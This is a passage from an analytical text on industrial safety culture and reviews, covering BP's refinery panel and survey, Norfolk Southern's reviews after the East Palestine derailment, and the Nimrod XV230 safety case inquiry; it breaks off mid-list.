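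BP had good reason to pay attention to personal safety. Driving accounted for 70 per cent of deaths among its employees and contractors in 2003, and the company set out to reduce it. But the targets gave managers little reason to look at anything else. The Texas City manager's 2005 performance contract covered recordable injuries, severe vehicle accidents, oil spills and greenhouse gases. Until 2006, the only safety measure in the contract of BP's head of refining and marketing was the frequency of injuries that kept people off work. Bonuses tied to injury rates could also discourage workers from reporting injuries.

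The panel proposed a temporary index that counted process incidents as well as the injuries they caused. In its worked example, a plant with 400 employees has ten fires, a large release of flammable material, eight other reportable releases, three injuries and one death. Each event counts as one, except the death, which counts as ten, so the total is 32. Dividing by 800,000 working hours and multiplying by 200,000 gives an index of 8.

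If everyone in that plant had escaped unhurt by luck, its injury rate from those events would be zero, but its index would still be 4.75 because the 19 fires and releases would still count. The index is crude, since a fire on a scaffold board counts as much as a larger one, and it covers only failures that have already happened. The panel therefore also wanted leading indicators that can reveal a weakness before an accident, such as the share of equipment overdue for inspection.

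### The survey and its results

The panel found no existing questionnaire on process safety culture that suited a refinery, so it wrote 65 statements of its own. Workers could agree, tend to agree, tend to disagree, disagree, or give no opinion. The statements covered reporting, commitment to safety, supervisors, procedures and equipment, workers' authority, and training. One was that the refinery gave adequate training on identifying hazards. Another was that workers generally didn't bother to report minor incidents, so agreeing with it counted as a negative answer.

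An outside firm ran the survey at all five sites over two weeks in May 2006. Answers were anonymous, and the panel promised not to report on any group of fewer than 15 people. Of 10,298 employees and contractors, 7,451 (72 per cent) took part. The last two columns below give the share who disagreed that their refinery's culture encouraged people to raise process safety concerns.

| Refinery | Workforce | Replies | Response rate | Operators who disagreed | Operations managers who disagreed |
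|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carson, California | 1,544 | 1,031 | 67% | 8% | 0% |
| Cherry Point, Washington | 1,450 | 1,078 | 74% | 1% | 5% |
| Texas City, Texas | 4,553 | 3,467 | 76% | 23% | 7% |
| Toledo, Ohio | 751 | 531 | 71% | 30% | 7% |
| Whiting, Indiana | 2,000 | 1,292 | 65% | 9% | 5% |

The replies listed by site add up to 52 fewer than the overall total, too few to affect the comparison.

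BP had not created a common safety culture across its refineries. Cherry Point and Carson did best, and the panel thought their cultures largely predated BP's purchase. Toledo, which BP had owned far longer than the others, had a weak culture. Texas City had long had the poorest, although the panel saw signs of improvement after a slow and careful restart in 2006.

Managers were usually more positive than the people who ran and repaired the equipment. At Texas City, 33 per cent of operators and 46 per cent of contractors said that process safety came second to production in their work group, against 7 per cent of operations managers. At Toledo, 54 per cent of operators disagreed that management put a high priority on process safety in its actions, compared with 12 per cent of operations managers.

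A gap like this doesn't show who is right. Toledo's hourly workers said that tight budgets left machinery unrepaired, and managers replied that maintenance budgets had risen every year since 2002. The panel treated the answers as perceptions and compared them with interviews, documents and its engineers' findings. Perceptions still matter, though, because people who expect to suffer for speaking up may keep quiet even if they are mistaken. About half of Toledo's operators believed they would suffer for challenging a management decision on process safety.

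The wording of a question also made a large difference. Only 12 per cent of Texas City's contractors disagreed that the culture encouraged people to raise concerns, but 61 per cent said that workers generally didn't bother to report minor incidents. A reviewer who had asked only the first question would have concluded that reporting among contractors was healthy.

Interviews revealed problems with competence that readers could not have understood from a survey percentage. Texas City workers said they took a computer-based safety test, wrote down the correct answers and then took the same test again. Some said supervisors had taken tests for them. The refinery had also had eight plant managers in six years. Toledo had a similar problem, and workers there said each new manager arrived with different priorities.

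### Ten recommendations and a monitor

The panel made ten recommendations in January 2007:

1. **Leadership:** the board and executives should set goals for process safety and act consistently with them.
2. **Management system:** BP should run one comprehensive system for finding and reducing process risks, with overdue actions reported to the board.
3. **Knowledge:** everyone from executives to contractors should have the process safety expertise their role requires.
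4. **Culture:** BP should build trust with its workforce, allow people to report most unsafe acts without fear of punishment, and repeat the survey after about a year.
5. **Accountability:** a significant part of pay should depend on process safety, and so should promotion.
6. **Support:** a full-time leader for process safety should assist the refineries' managers.
7. **Indicators:** BP should adopt a reasonable set of process safety measures within six months, without waiting for a perfect one.
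8. **Audits:** qualified auditors, sometimes from outside BP, should check what happens in the plant as well as the paperwork.
9. **Monitoring:** the board should track progress with the help of an independent monitor and report to the public.
10. **Industry leadership:** BP should become a recognised leader in process safety.

BP announced on the day of publication that it would implement them, Reliable Plant reported.

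The ninth recommendation, for an independent monitor, addressed a weakness that the panel had seen repeatedly at BP. The company found many of its own faults and fixed many of them promptly, but it did not always track the rest to completion, and the same audit findings recurred. The monitor would serve for at least five calendar years and report annually to the board, which would publish each report. BP would supply technical support and expertise, and the board would devise a process to protect the monitor's independence.

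The monitor's influence came from the board's attention and from publication, as it could not order a repair, shut down a unit or fine anyone. That was a limited safeguard, because the panel had also found that the board had not made sure managers put an effective process safety system in place. CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*, which announced the agency's final report on the explosion, called for BP to add a director with expertise in process safety. Without such a director, a board might struggle to judge whether the monitor's criticisms were serious.

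BP's board appointed L. Duane Wilson, a retired ConocoPhillips executive who had sat on the panel, as monitor for a five-year term that ended in 2012. He knew the refineries and what each recommendation meant, but he was also assessing a programme he had helped to design. The panel had defined the monitor's task as reporting on its recommendations, so even a favourable final report could show only that BP had carried them out, not that major accidents had become less likely.

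OSHA provided a harsher check during Wilson's term. In 2005 BP had paid a $21 million fine to settle more than 300 alleged violations at Texas City and agreed to correct the hazards. In October 2009 the agency proposed a further $87 million in penalties, mostly because it believed BP had not corrected them. BP contested the penalties, then agreed in August 2010 to pay $50.6 million. An annual report to the board was evidently not enough to get Texas City fixed on time.

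### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, in the third year of the monitor's term, an explosion on the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people and caused a vast oil spill. BP was in charge of the well, and the contractor Transocean owned the rig. This was another process safety disaster at a site with a good injury record, and managers from both companies were visiting that day partly to praise the crew for seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day's work.

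The CSB had asked for a review of BP's refineries, and the panel's charter followed that request, so neither the panel nor the monitor examined drilling. A different part of BP ran the offshore wells, with its own managers, contractors and engineering. The disaster is therefore not evidence of whether the refineries had improved, and it would be wrong to count it as a failure of recommendations that nobody had applied to the rig.

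The blowout does count against the panel's narrow scope. The panel addressed its first recommendation to the parent company's directors and chief executive, who were responsible for drilling as well as refining. It also knew that BP had failed to apply the lessons of the 2000 accidents at Grangemouth, in Scotland, across its US refineries. A charter covering all of BP's hazardous operations would at least have required someone to ask whether the rigs were also relying on injury rates to judge safety. That might not have prevented the blowout, which had technical causes and involved several companies.

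The report's influence outside BP was also uneven. Two years after it was published, Rodriguez et al. (2011), in *Impact of BP Baker Report*, asked people in the process safety field about it. The 384 who replied subscribed to a specialist email list, so they were more likely than most to have read the report. They considered it important and thought its findings applied to other plants, but Rodriguez et al. found that few organisations had used the panel's survey, although it was free to copy.

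### Two models from the nuclear industry

The BP survey had no earlier results to compare with, at BP or anywhere else. A regulator that uses the same model for many organisations over several years can avoid this problem. The FAA has adopted one from the International Atomic Energy Agency, both for surveying its own staff and for overseeing the companies it regulates. Beckel, Yetter and Worthington (2026), in *A Targeted Review of Safety Culture Interventions*, list its ten traits:

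- leadership responsibility
- individual responsibility
- communication
- questioning attitude
- raising concerns
- respectful work environment
- decision making
- continuous learning
- problem identification and resolution
- work planning

A single score would hide differences between some traits. For example, an employee may feel free to report a fault (raising concerns) while the company leaves it unrepaired (problem identification and resolution). The FAA has repeated its staff survey every year, so it can see which trait is changing.

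Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) commissioned a questionnaire from researchers at Alliance Manchester Business School. The questionnaire covers six dimensions: senior leadership, line management, immersion (how valued and engaged employees feel), accountability, challenge and reporting. The researchers found that disengagement harmed safety culture but did not find that increasing engagement among already engaged staff improved it, so they designed the questions to detect disengagement.

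ONR's *A Practical Guide for Enhancing Safety Culture* (2026) explains why the tool treats senior leaders and line managers separately. In the first validation study, British nuclear workers rated their line managers significantly higher than their senior leaders, especially for consistency, and a single question about "management" would have blended the two ratings. ONR also tells companies to combine the scores with interviews and other qualitative evidence, then to act and measure again.

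ONR describes the tool as psychometrically validated, which generally means that statistical tests support the grouping of the questions and the consistency of the answers. Finding out whether plants with low scores have more accidents takes a different kind of study.

### How an average can hide a failing group

Any of these surveys can mislead if someone reports only the average. Suppose 1,000 people at an imaginary refinery say whether they can raise concerns safely. The table gives the share of negative answers in two successive years.

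| Group | Replies | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance technicians | 100 | 60% (60 people) | 70% (70 people) |
| Everyone else | 900 | 8% (72 people) | 4% (36 people) |
| Whole site | 1,000 | 13.2% (132 people) | 10.6% (106 people) |

The BP panel thought that negative answers deserved more attention as they approached 20 per cent, and particular attention from management above 25 per cent. Most of this refinery's technicians are afraid to mention a corroded pipe, though they would be the first to notice one. The number who are afraid is growing, even though the refinery looks acceptable in the first year and better in the second.

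A low response rate in a group with more negative views can make the site average look even better. If only 40 of the 100 technicians had replied in the first year, with the same 60 per cent negative, the site's negative share would have been 10.2 per cent instead of 13.2 per cent.

Toledo came close to this. Fewer than 25 of its 531 replies came from maintenance technicians, 44 per cent of whom felt their supervisors did not encourage them to report unsafe conditions. Even if every technician had switched from a positive to a negative answer, the site average would have moved by less than five percentage points. The panel found the problem because it broke the results down by job. It couldn't do so for Toledo's maintenance managers because there were fewer than 15 of them, too few under the anonymity rule. For groups that small, a reviewer has to rely on interviews.

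BP's ordinary reporting had the same flaw. Each refinery sent its safety data upwards, but the figures that formally reached the refining and marketing division were no longer broken down by refinery.

### Whether the scores predict accidents

Key, Hu and colleagues (2023) searched four decades of research for the FAA and selected 184 of 538 sources for *Safety Culture Assessment and Continuous Improvement in Aviation*. They report that a positive safety culture is associated with fewer accidents, better compliance and less burnout, and that these relationships are stable across industries and countries. They conclude that it is reasonable to hypothesise that improving culture will improve outcomes, but warn that many assessment tools are poorly validated.

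The research began with a 1980 study by the psychologist Dov Zohar. He gave a 40-item questionnaire to workers in 20 industrial organisations, and the scores matched experienced inspectors' ratings of each organisation's safety. This is useful evidence that workers and inspectors notice similar things, but an inspector's rating is still an opinion, and both groups might respond to the same visible signs of good management.

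A bigger difficulty is that BP's workers answered the survey 14 months after the explosion. Texas City's low scores therefore did not predict it, and the explosion may have lowered them. A fair test would measure safety culture before the accidents it is meant to predict.

Sharon Clarke made this comparison in a 2006 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) that Key and colleagues cite. She found only a weak overall link between safety climate and accidents, but the link was more reliable in studies that measured climate before accidents. A 2010 meta-analysis led by Jeremy Beus found that past injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than the climate predicted later injuries. A poor score is therefore of some use in predicting future accidents, but it partly reflects past ones.

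These studies mostly count injuries to individual workers, the same kind of outcome that misled BP. Process disasters are too rare for most researchers to study in this way. If 50 refineries with a poor culture each had a 2 per cent chance of a major explosion every year, and 50 with a good culture each had a 1 per cent chance, we would expect an average of one explosion a year in the first group and one every two years in the second. The difference in a single year would mostly reflect chance, even though the poor refineries were twice as dangerous. A survey score is more useful for deciding where to send an engineer than for estimating the probability of a disaster.

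### Attempts to change a culture

A survey of safety culture is of little use if nothing can change that culture. Beckel and colleagues looked for peer-reviewed studies of deliberate attempts to improve it. In their most striking example, workers at a US railway gave one another feedback on unsafe behaviour, the railway analysed and fixed safety problems, and its leaders received training. Risky behaviour fell by 80 per cent, derailments and other incidents fell by 81 per cent, and trust between managers and workers improved.

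This is better evidence than a correlation because the railway changed something and then measured incidents as well as attitudes. But it made all three changes together, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered. Fixing the reported problems may have made the work safer even if nobody's assumptions had changed. Results from one railway also don't show that the same programme would work in a refinery or an aircraft factory.

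Other examples in the review are weaker. Beckel and colleagues see grounds for hope in NASA's safety culture programme, which has run for 16 years with awards, training and regular assessments, but they give no accident figures for it. They also cite an analysis of 70 countries in which airlines had better safety records where regulation was stricter. Those countries had better-developed aviation infrastructure too, which might explain some of the difference.

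Beckel and colleagues found no interventions for two of the ten traits, decision making and questioning attitude. A questioning attitude means staying alert to assumptions and conditions that could make work unsafe. At Texas City, BP's own investigators found that the refinery had put office trailers within 150 feet of a stack that vented flammable vapour, and that nobody had questioned their location.

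## Norfolk Southern: three reviews of one railway

Norfolk Southern is a large freight railway in the eastern United States. After one of its trains derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023, its regulator, a consultant it hired and the federal accident investigator all examined the company. Comparing their reviews gives a rough idea of how far the findings depend on the reviewer, which readers can't tell from a single review.

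### The derailment and the accidents around it

On 3 February 2023 a wheel bearing on the train's 23rd car overheated, the axle separated and the train left the track. The NTSB concluded that the fire probably began when flammable liquid escaped from a punctured DOT-111 tank car, and that the continued use of this design for hazardous cargo had made the fire and the chemical release worse. About 2,000 residents had to leave their homes, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *NTSB criticizes decisions in the Ohio Norfolk Southern derailment, pushes reforms*.

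Five other tank cars held vinyl chloride, a toxic and flammable chemical used to make plastics. On the afternoon of 6 February, Norfolk Southern's contractor blew them open and burned the contents. This procedure, called vent and burn, is a last resort for stopping a tank from exploding. Nobody reported an injury during the derailment or the emergency response. The NTSB later judged the burn "unnecessary" (*Failed Wheel Bearing Caused Norfolk Southern Train Derailment in East Palestine, Ohio*, 2024).

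The railway had other recent accidents. On 7 March 2023 the NTSB (2023) announced that it had sent teams to five significant Norfolk Southern accidents in 15 months. Three of them each killed a worker: a contractor's employee struck by a track machine, a trainee conductor hit by steel protruding from another train, and an employee who died in Cleveland that day. Another Norfolk Southern train, more than two and a half miles long, had derailed near Springfield, Ohio, on 4 March.

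### Who the three reviewers were

| | Regulator | Hired consultant | Accident investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) | Atkins Nuclear Secured | NTSB |
| Who ordered it | The US transportation secretary | Norfolk Southern | The NTSB, under its mandate from Congress |
| Who paid | The public | Norfolk Southern | The public |
| Access | Legal power to inspect the railway and its records | Whatever the company allowed | Legal power to obtain evidence and testimony |
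| Subject | Operations and safety culture | Safety culture, training and oversight | One derailment and the response to it |
| Time taken | Five months from announcement to report | Four months from appointment to first report | 17 months from accident to final report |
| Published | A 143-page report | A four-page summary | A full report, two sets of evidence and hearing transcripts |

The FRA enforces railway safety rules. Transportation secretary Pete Buttigieg ordered its review, which the U.S. Department of Transportation (2023) announced on 8 March as a 60-day safety assessment. When the resulting report came out that August, Newsday reported that the FRA's head, Amit Bose, had called it the first of its kind.

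Norfolk Southern appointed the consultant Atkins in May 2023, and Atkins reported directly to the railway's chief executive, Alan Shaw, according to Progressive Railroading's *Consultant issues initial report on safety at Norfolk Southern* (2023). The team's leader, Kirk Donald, was a retired admiral who had been responsible for the safe operation of the US Navy's nuclear-powered warships. Two of his colleagues had each spent 34 years in the naval nuclear programme. BP had also put a former head of that programme on its refinery panel. This background is appealing because the Navy's reactor crews change often and must follow strict routines. But a railway's employees are scattered over thousands of miles of track and belong to more than a dozen unions.

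Atkins Nuclear Secured's team visited Norfolk Southern's headquarters and 26 field locations and met representatives of 13 unions, according to its *Summary of Initial Observations, Opportunities for Improvement, and Recommendations* (2023). The team read documents, toured facilities, sat in on ordinary meetings and watched people work. It also held "deep dives", group discussions among people involved in a past accident or injury, which showed the team how well the company worked out causes and solved problems. However, the summary contains no survey results and doesn't give the number of interviews, so readers can't tell at how many of the 26 locations employees distrusted management.

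The NTSB took far longer and published far more. It released one set of evidence before a public hearing in June 2023, later adding the hearing transcripts, and a second set in January 2024 (NTSB, 2024, *Opening Statement*). At its June 2024 meeting, the board considered 37 findings (Sneider, 2024, *Insights, fallout from NTSB's final report on East Palestine derailment*). The final report followed on 16 July with 34 new recommendations (Vantuono, 2024, *NTSB Issues Final East Palestine Report*).

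The NTSB had also opened a separate investigation into Norfolk Southern's organisation and safety culture, which would have been a closer match for the other two reviews. It was the first of its type in the rail industry since 2014, according to SEJ's *NTSB Opens Special Probe Of Norfolk Southern Safety Practices And Culture*. It is unclear whether the NTSB finished it. The NTSB's derailment report is about one train, so it can't be taken as an assessment of the whole railway's culture.

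### Where their findings overlapped

All three reviewers criticised the handling of trackside detectors, which check passing trains for faults such as hot bearings. The NTSB found that the monitoring system had failed to diagnose the hot bearing in time to prevent the derailment. Atkins wanted a consistent process for responding to alerts, including clear command of the response. The FRA had also found poor responses to alerts, according to Trains' *Safety consultant identifies ways Norfolk Southern can improve*.

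These weaknesses are separate, because staff could still be unsure whether to stop the train after a railway installed more detectors, and even perfectly trained staff could get a warning too late to use it.

Both culture reviews found that workers distrusted management and that the railway was short of staff, and both called for better training. The FRA added that Norfolk Southern was too often content to meet the minimum legal requirements.

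Atkins found that supervisors relied mainly on punishment. It recommended that they begin with coaching for minor errors and keep discipline for serious or repeated failings. This approach is close to James Reason's just culture, though the summary doesn't mention his substitution test. Atkins also told supervisors not to pass schedule pressure on to the people doing the work.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two reviews may not have been independent. The FRA published its assessment about a month before Atkins delivered its summary, so Atkins could have read it. Both reviewers also heard from the same workforce. If union officials gave each of them the same complaints, the two reports would agree even if neither reviewer had checked anything.

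BNSF, another large freight railway, had some of the same problems. When the FRA assessed it in 2024, the agency again found front-line workers who feared discipline if they reported a hazard, according to ABC News' *Railroad BNSF stresses safety but is still held back*. The FRA said some of BNSF's problems had been common across the industry for years. A reviewer who knew American freight railways could therefore have guessed several of the findings before visiting Norfolk Southern.

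### What the consultant and the investigator each added

Atkins advised Norfolk Southern to look for ways of spreading senior staff across shifts, on terms those staff would accept. Seniority rules generally let long-serving railway workers choose their shifts first, which can leave newcomers working together at night with few people to learn from. A headcount would not reveal this problem, because a yard could have enough experienced staff in total but almost none at night.

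Atkins also wanted a group of managers with field experience to watch work and report directly to headquarters as well as to local leaders. The idea may have come from the team's naval background, since one member had been a senior field representative in the nuclear programme. Atkins called these managers "independent", but they would be independent only of the local operation. Norfolk Southern would still employ them, as Boeing employs its unit members.

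Atkins saw departments in rail yards working to separate objectives. It suggested putting one superintendent in charge of each yard to balance those objectives. It also found that the condition of facilities ranged from outstanding to substandard, and asked the company to restore the worst first.

The NTSB's additions mostly concerned the emergency. It found that volunteer firefighters lacked adequate training, that information about the train's cargo reached responders late, and that some hazard placards were illegible. These problems, and the decision to burn the vinyl chloride, have little to do with whether track workers trust their managers, so even a fully accurate culture review could miss them all.

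The consultant and the investigator gave quite different impressions of emergency response at Norfolk Southern. Atkins praised the railway's "strong action and commitment" after the derailment and listed its Safety Train, which trains emergency responders, among its best practices. Their accounts don't strictly conflict, since a good course may reach too few volunteers and a company may act with commitment after making a bad decision. Still, someone who read only Atkins's summary would have had no reason to suspect that the railway had mishandled the emergency.

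### Did it matter who paid?

Norfolk Southern paid for the Atkins review, but the summary still described distrust, understaffing and punitive supervisors, which suggests that the company's money did not simply buy a favourable verdict. The company deserves credit for publishing the summary and for letting the review team talk to 13 unions.

The payment may have had subtler effects. Atkins introduced its findings by calling the railway "a high-performing organization", weeks after the FRA had criticised it for settling for the minimum. Atkins also expected to keep working for the company, since the last of its contract's three phases was two to three years of advice on carrying out the recommendations. A consultant in that position has a reason to find faults, because they create work, but less reason to find one that would embarrass the chief executive it reports to.

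The client also decided how much the public could see. Atkins may have given executives a much harsher account in private, with names and locations. The published version was four pages long, and an outsider can do little with a phrase such as "rebuild relationships" without knowing what damaged them.

The NTSB's findings differed more because of the question it had to answer than because of how it was funded. It had to explain one accident, so it examined tank cars and fire services, which neither culture review had set out to judge. The length of its inquiry and its powers to obtain evidence probably also helped.

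Public funding didn't spare the NTSB from pressure. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the railway had repeatedly tried to interfere with the investigation and shape its conclusions about the vent and burn (ABC News, *NTSB chair says Norfolk Southern interfered with derailment probe*). "It is not our role to defend Norfolk Southern," she said (Fortune, 2024). The company replied that it had cooperated fully and ethically at all times. Whichever account is right, the NTSB could air the dispute at a public meeting it controlled, while a consultant under similar pressure from a client would have no such platform.

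The case of one railway isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, because the three reviewers differed in who paid them, what powers and staff they had, when they worked and what they examined. It does suggest that a hired reviewer can identify many of the same cultural problems as a regulator. That is some reason to trust the faults such a reviewer reports, but much less reason to trust its praise or to assume that it reported every fault.

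### What the railway did next

Norfolk Southern made its first promise on 2 March 2023, before any of the reviews, when it said it would join a federal system through which railway workers confidentially report close calls. By August it had not joined, and Pennsylvania's senators, Fetterman and Casey (2023), wrote to ask whether it still intended to. The railway signed an agreement with the FRA and the unions in February 2024 and began a pilot at Atlanta, Elkhart and Roanoke the next month. In a letter to federal officials that April, Norfolk Southern described this as the first such programme at a Class I railway, the category for the largest companies.

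In response to Atkins, the company created an executive post to gather ideas from front-line staff, according to FreightWaves' *Norfolk Southern to create executive role as part of safety revamp*. It was already hiring managers and workers and adding field safety representatives when Atkins's summary came out. By June 2024 it said it had also installed 187 more hot-bearing detectors and 17 acoustic ones, which detect the sound of a damaged bearing. This is the easiest of its claims to check, because an outsider can count detectors.

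Progress on the FRA's recommendations is harder to verify. According to the April 2024 letter, about two-thirds of the resulting action items were complete. Ten weeks later, on the day of the NTSB's meeting, the company announced that it had substantially addressed the recommendations and had launched initiatives to implement every item, according to Georgia CEO's *Norfolk Southern Substantially Addresses the FRA's Safety Culture Assessment Recommendations* (2024). Launching an initiative such as a training course does not show that it was finished or that it regained workers' trust. The announcement also gave the company's own judgement of its progress rather than the regulator's.

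John Fleps, the railway's vice-president for safety, told Railway Technology that there had been "a major shift for the better" in how it worked with unions. Around the time of her criticism, Homendy spoke at a company seminar on safety culture that labour leaders attended. The railway then endorsed the NTSB's policy recommendations, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *After scathing NTSB hearing, Norfolk Southern pledges to improve safety*.

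The accident figures partly support the company. In its response to the NTSB, Norfolk Southern reported that its mainline accident rate fell 38 per cent in 2023. Both culture reviews came out in the second half of that year, so their recommendations can explain only part of the fall. In the company's January results (Norfolk Southern, 2026), Mark George, who had replaced Shaw as chief executive, claimed that its injury and accident rates for 2025 were the best in more than a decade.

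The railway reported 1.43 train accidents per million train-miles, the FRA's measure, for the first quarter of 2026. MarketBeat's *Norfolk Southern Q1 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026) reports that this was 37 per cent better than a year earlier, so the earlier rate must have been about 2.3. One quarter is a short period, but the direction matches the company's annual claim. Although most train accidents are minor, their rate is a better guide to the risk of another East Palestine than the injury rates that reassured BP.

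Union-aligned coverage was less favourable. Norfolk Southern and Union Pacific together accounted for half of the industry's accidents and federal safety citations in fiscal 2025, according to People's World's *Two freight railroads account for half of industry safety problems* (2026). This doesn't contradict the railway's figures, because companies that run more trains tend to have more accidents, and a combined share doesn't show whether either company is improving.

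In August 2024, two months after Norfolk Southern said it had substantially addressed the FRA's recommendations, a free-rolling car seriously injured a conductor at a yard in Norfolk, Virginia. Trains (2025) reported that the NTSB found he had not confirmed the car was stationary before stepping into its path, and that the railway's operating rules did not explicitly require him to. One injury can't show that the wider programme failed, but the missing requirement is a weakness in the written rules, which a company can correct more easily than distrust.

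Atkins urged the railway to keep hiring until it had resolved critical staff shortages. By early 2026 it had about 6 per cent fewer qualified train crew than a year before. It may have needed fewer people, because it was carrying slightly fewer shipments and sending out replacement crews less often. The company's headline figures do not cover crew schedules or fatigue, so they do not show whether the remaining crews are still stretched.

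Atkins's follow-up work was due to end by about late 2026. Union Pacific plans to buy Norfolk Southern. If regulators approve the merger, Union Pacific's managers will decide how much of the safety programme to keep.

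## The Nimrod review: a safety case written while expertise was lost

A merger can break up the safety arrangements of the organisations it combines. In April 2000 Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD) merged the logistics organisations of the army, navy and air force, and the head of the new body set it a target to cut its costs by a fifth. The new body included the project team for the Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft that had entered service in 1969. Between 2001 and 2005 the team oversaw the writing of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The finished case classed a fire hazard as tolerable, and that hazard destroyed a Nimrod in 2006.

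### The loss of XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 refuelled in mid-air from a tanker on its way to a surveillance mission over Afghanistan. Eleven minutes later, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the crew had warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor. Within a minute the fire had breached the pressure hull. The crew put on oxygen masks, declared an emergency and turned towards Kandahar, but the aircraft exploded before they could land. All 14 people on board died. The crew could not have put the fire out because it was in a part of the lower fuselage that they could not reach and that had no automatic extinguishers.

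Enemy forces near the crash site cut the investigation there short, and most of the wreckage later disappeared. A military board of inquiry spent seven months working from photographs and recovered recording equipment. It concluded that fuel had probably collected in a bay next to a tank and caught fire on a hot-air duct.

The manufacturers had created this hazard in stages. Hawker Siddeley fitted the hot duct in about 1969. British Aerospace added a supplementary conditioning pack in about 1979 and permanent mid-air refuelling equipment in about 1989.

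### An inquiry that named people

In December 2007 the Defence Secretary appointed a senior barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to review the wider causes. He was to assess responsibility for any failures and the lessons to be learned. *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, a critic's web page, quotes the rest of his terms of reference, which were to examine how safety cases were compiled, taking account of the best civilian and military practice, and to make recommendations as soon as practicable. He could issue an interim report if he thought the remaining Nimrods were unsafe to fly, but he never found this necessary.

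Haddon-Cave's formal position was weak. He had no statutory powers and worked in MOD premises, with some staff on loan from the ministry he was judging, as Pennington notes in *Normalisation of Deviance*. Even so, he interviewed hundreds of witnesses of all ranks and studied thousands of documents over some 20 months, according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*. That suggests the ministry cooperated. Pennington thought the conclusions left no doubt about the inquiry's independence.

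*The Nimrod Review* was published in October 2009. Haddon-Cave made significant criticisms of ten people: three at the manufacturer BAE Systems, three in the MOD's Nimrod team, two at the defence technology company QinetiQ and two former heads of the merged logistics body. He wrote that he had named people only where it was "necessary, fair, proportionate and in the public interest" (quoted in SKYbrary's *Nimrod Review*).

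One argument for naming individuals is that the MOD delegated authority for airworthiness to specific people by letter. Each had accepted a personal duty, and a finding against "the ministry" would have left nobody answerable for it. But naming people could discourage witnesses from speaking freely to the next inquiry, which is one reason the Canadian board that investigated the *Titan* is not allowed to assign fault. It can also make an organisation's failure look like the failings of a few people.

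James Reason's substitution test gives different results for different people here. A careful colleague would not have signed off reports without reading them. It is much less clear that another officer would have resisted a savings target that ministers supported. Haddon-Cave accepted that pressure on the Nimrod team partly explained its leader's failures but did not think it excused them.

### How the safety case went wrong

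From September 2002, regulations required safety cases for military aircraft. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case and the MOD team the third, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took four years, and BAE charged several hundred thousand pounds for its part. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in his executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

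BAE was supposed to identify the hazards, judge how serious each one was and give evidence that it was controlled. It left 40 per cent of them "Open", many with only a vague note that further work was needed, and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Some hazards, including H73, the risk of fire from the hot duct, were in both groups, so the figures can't be added together.

At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. Everyone signed the work off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon, according to Haddon-Cave's *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017).

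QinetiQ was supposed to catch such gaps, but it had never clarified its own role. It sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting and approved the work without having read any of BAE's reports. The MOD team had not read them carefully either. It had left the project to a relatively junior person with too little supervision and never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the result, so nobody had checked the safety case.

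The MOD team then classified the remaining hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". In November 2004, while the safety case was in progress, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a wake-up call.

The crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, were the people most likely to know where an ageing Nimrod leaked fuel. But they had no part in writing the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed.

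Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the search for hazards as paperwork. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* highlights Haddon-Cave's description of the work as "archaeological": the safety case's authors dug out old design documents when they should have analysed the aircraft afresh.

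Thirty years without a particular accident is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If a fleet had a 2 per cent chance each year of losing an aircraft to a certain kind of fire, it would have about a 55 per cent chance of going 30 years without such a loss. The Nimrod's equipment and use had also changed. For its first 20 years it had no permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling, and the RAF used the fleet much more heavily from the late 1990s, over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq.

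Haddon-Cave believed that the military's safety cases in general had become "paper safety". Consultants padded them to justify their invoices and gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. The safety cases described aircraft as they were designed, ignoring decades of wear. Auditors checked that the process had been followed and seldom asked whether the argument was any good. Lord Cullen had already heard similar complaints about railway safety cases during his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash.

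Many safety cases use a diagram that breaks a main claim down into smaller claims and the evidence for each. If the main claim is that the aircraft is safe, the people writing the safety case will tend to look for supporting evidence and stop when they have enough. AI developers face the same temptation when they write safety cases for models they want to release. John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York advised writers to argue instead that the risks are controlled, and to show where they are not yet controlled well enough. Kelly also warned that many projects had someone to build the argument but nobody with the skill to challenge it.

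Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable when used properly. He recommended that the MOD write them in-house, give maintainers and operators a major role, and rename them "risk cases". He also wanted them to be short, readable and in proportion to the risk. Writing them in-house would bring the work closer to people who know the aircraft, but outsiders would still need to challenge it, because the MOD has an interest in keeping its aircraft flying.

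### How the ministry lost its airworthiness expertise

In July 1998 a team from the RAF's Inspectorate of Flight Safety reported low staffing, declining experience and poor morale in the Nimrod force. It warned that keeping old aircraft safe with shrinking resources would need very attentive management. The warnings were dismissed at a meeting that September as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment", according to *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, the Nimrod review's chapter on the period.

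The government's Strategic Defence Review of the same year led to years of savings and reorganisation. By 2000 the new Defence Logistics Organisation faced three demands at once:

- a 3 per cent cut in the defence budget over three years
- assumed efficiency savings of 3 per cent a year for four years
- its own target of a 20 per cent reduction in costs by 2005–06

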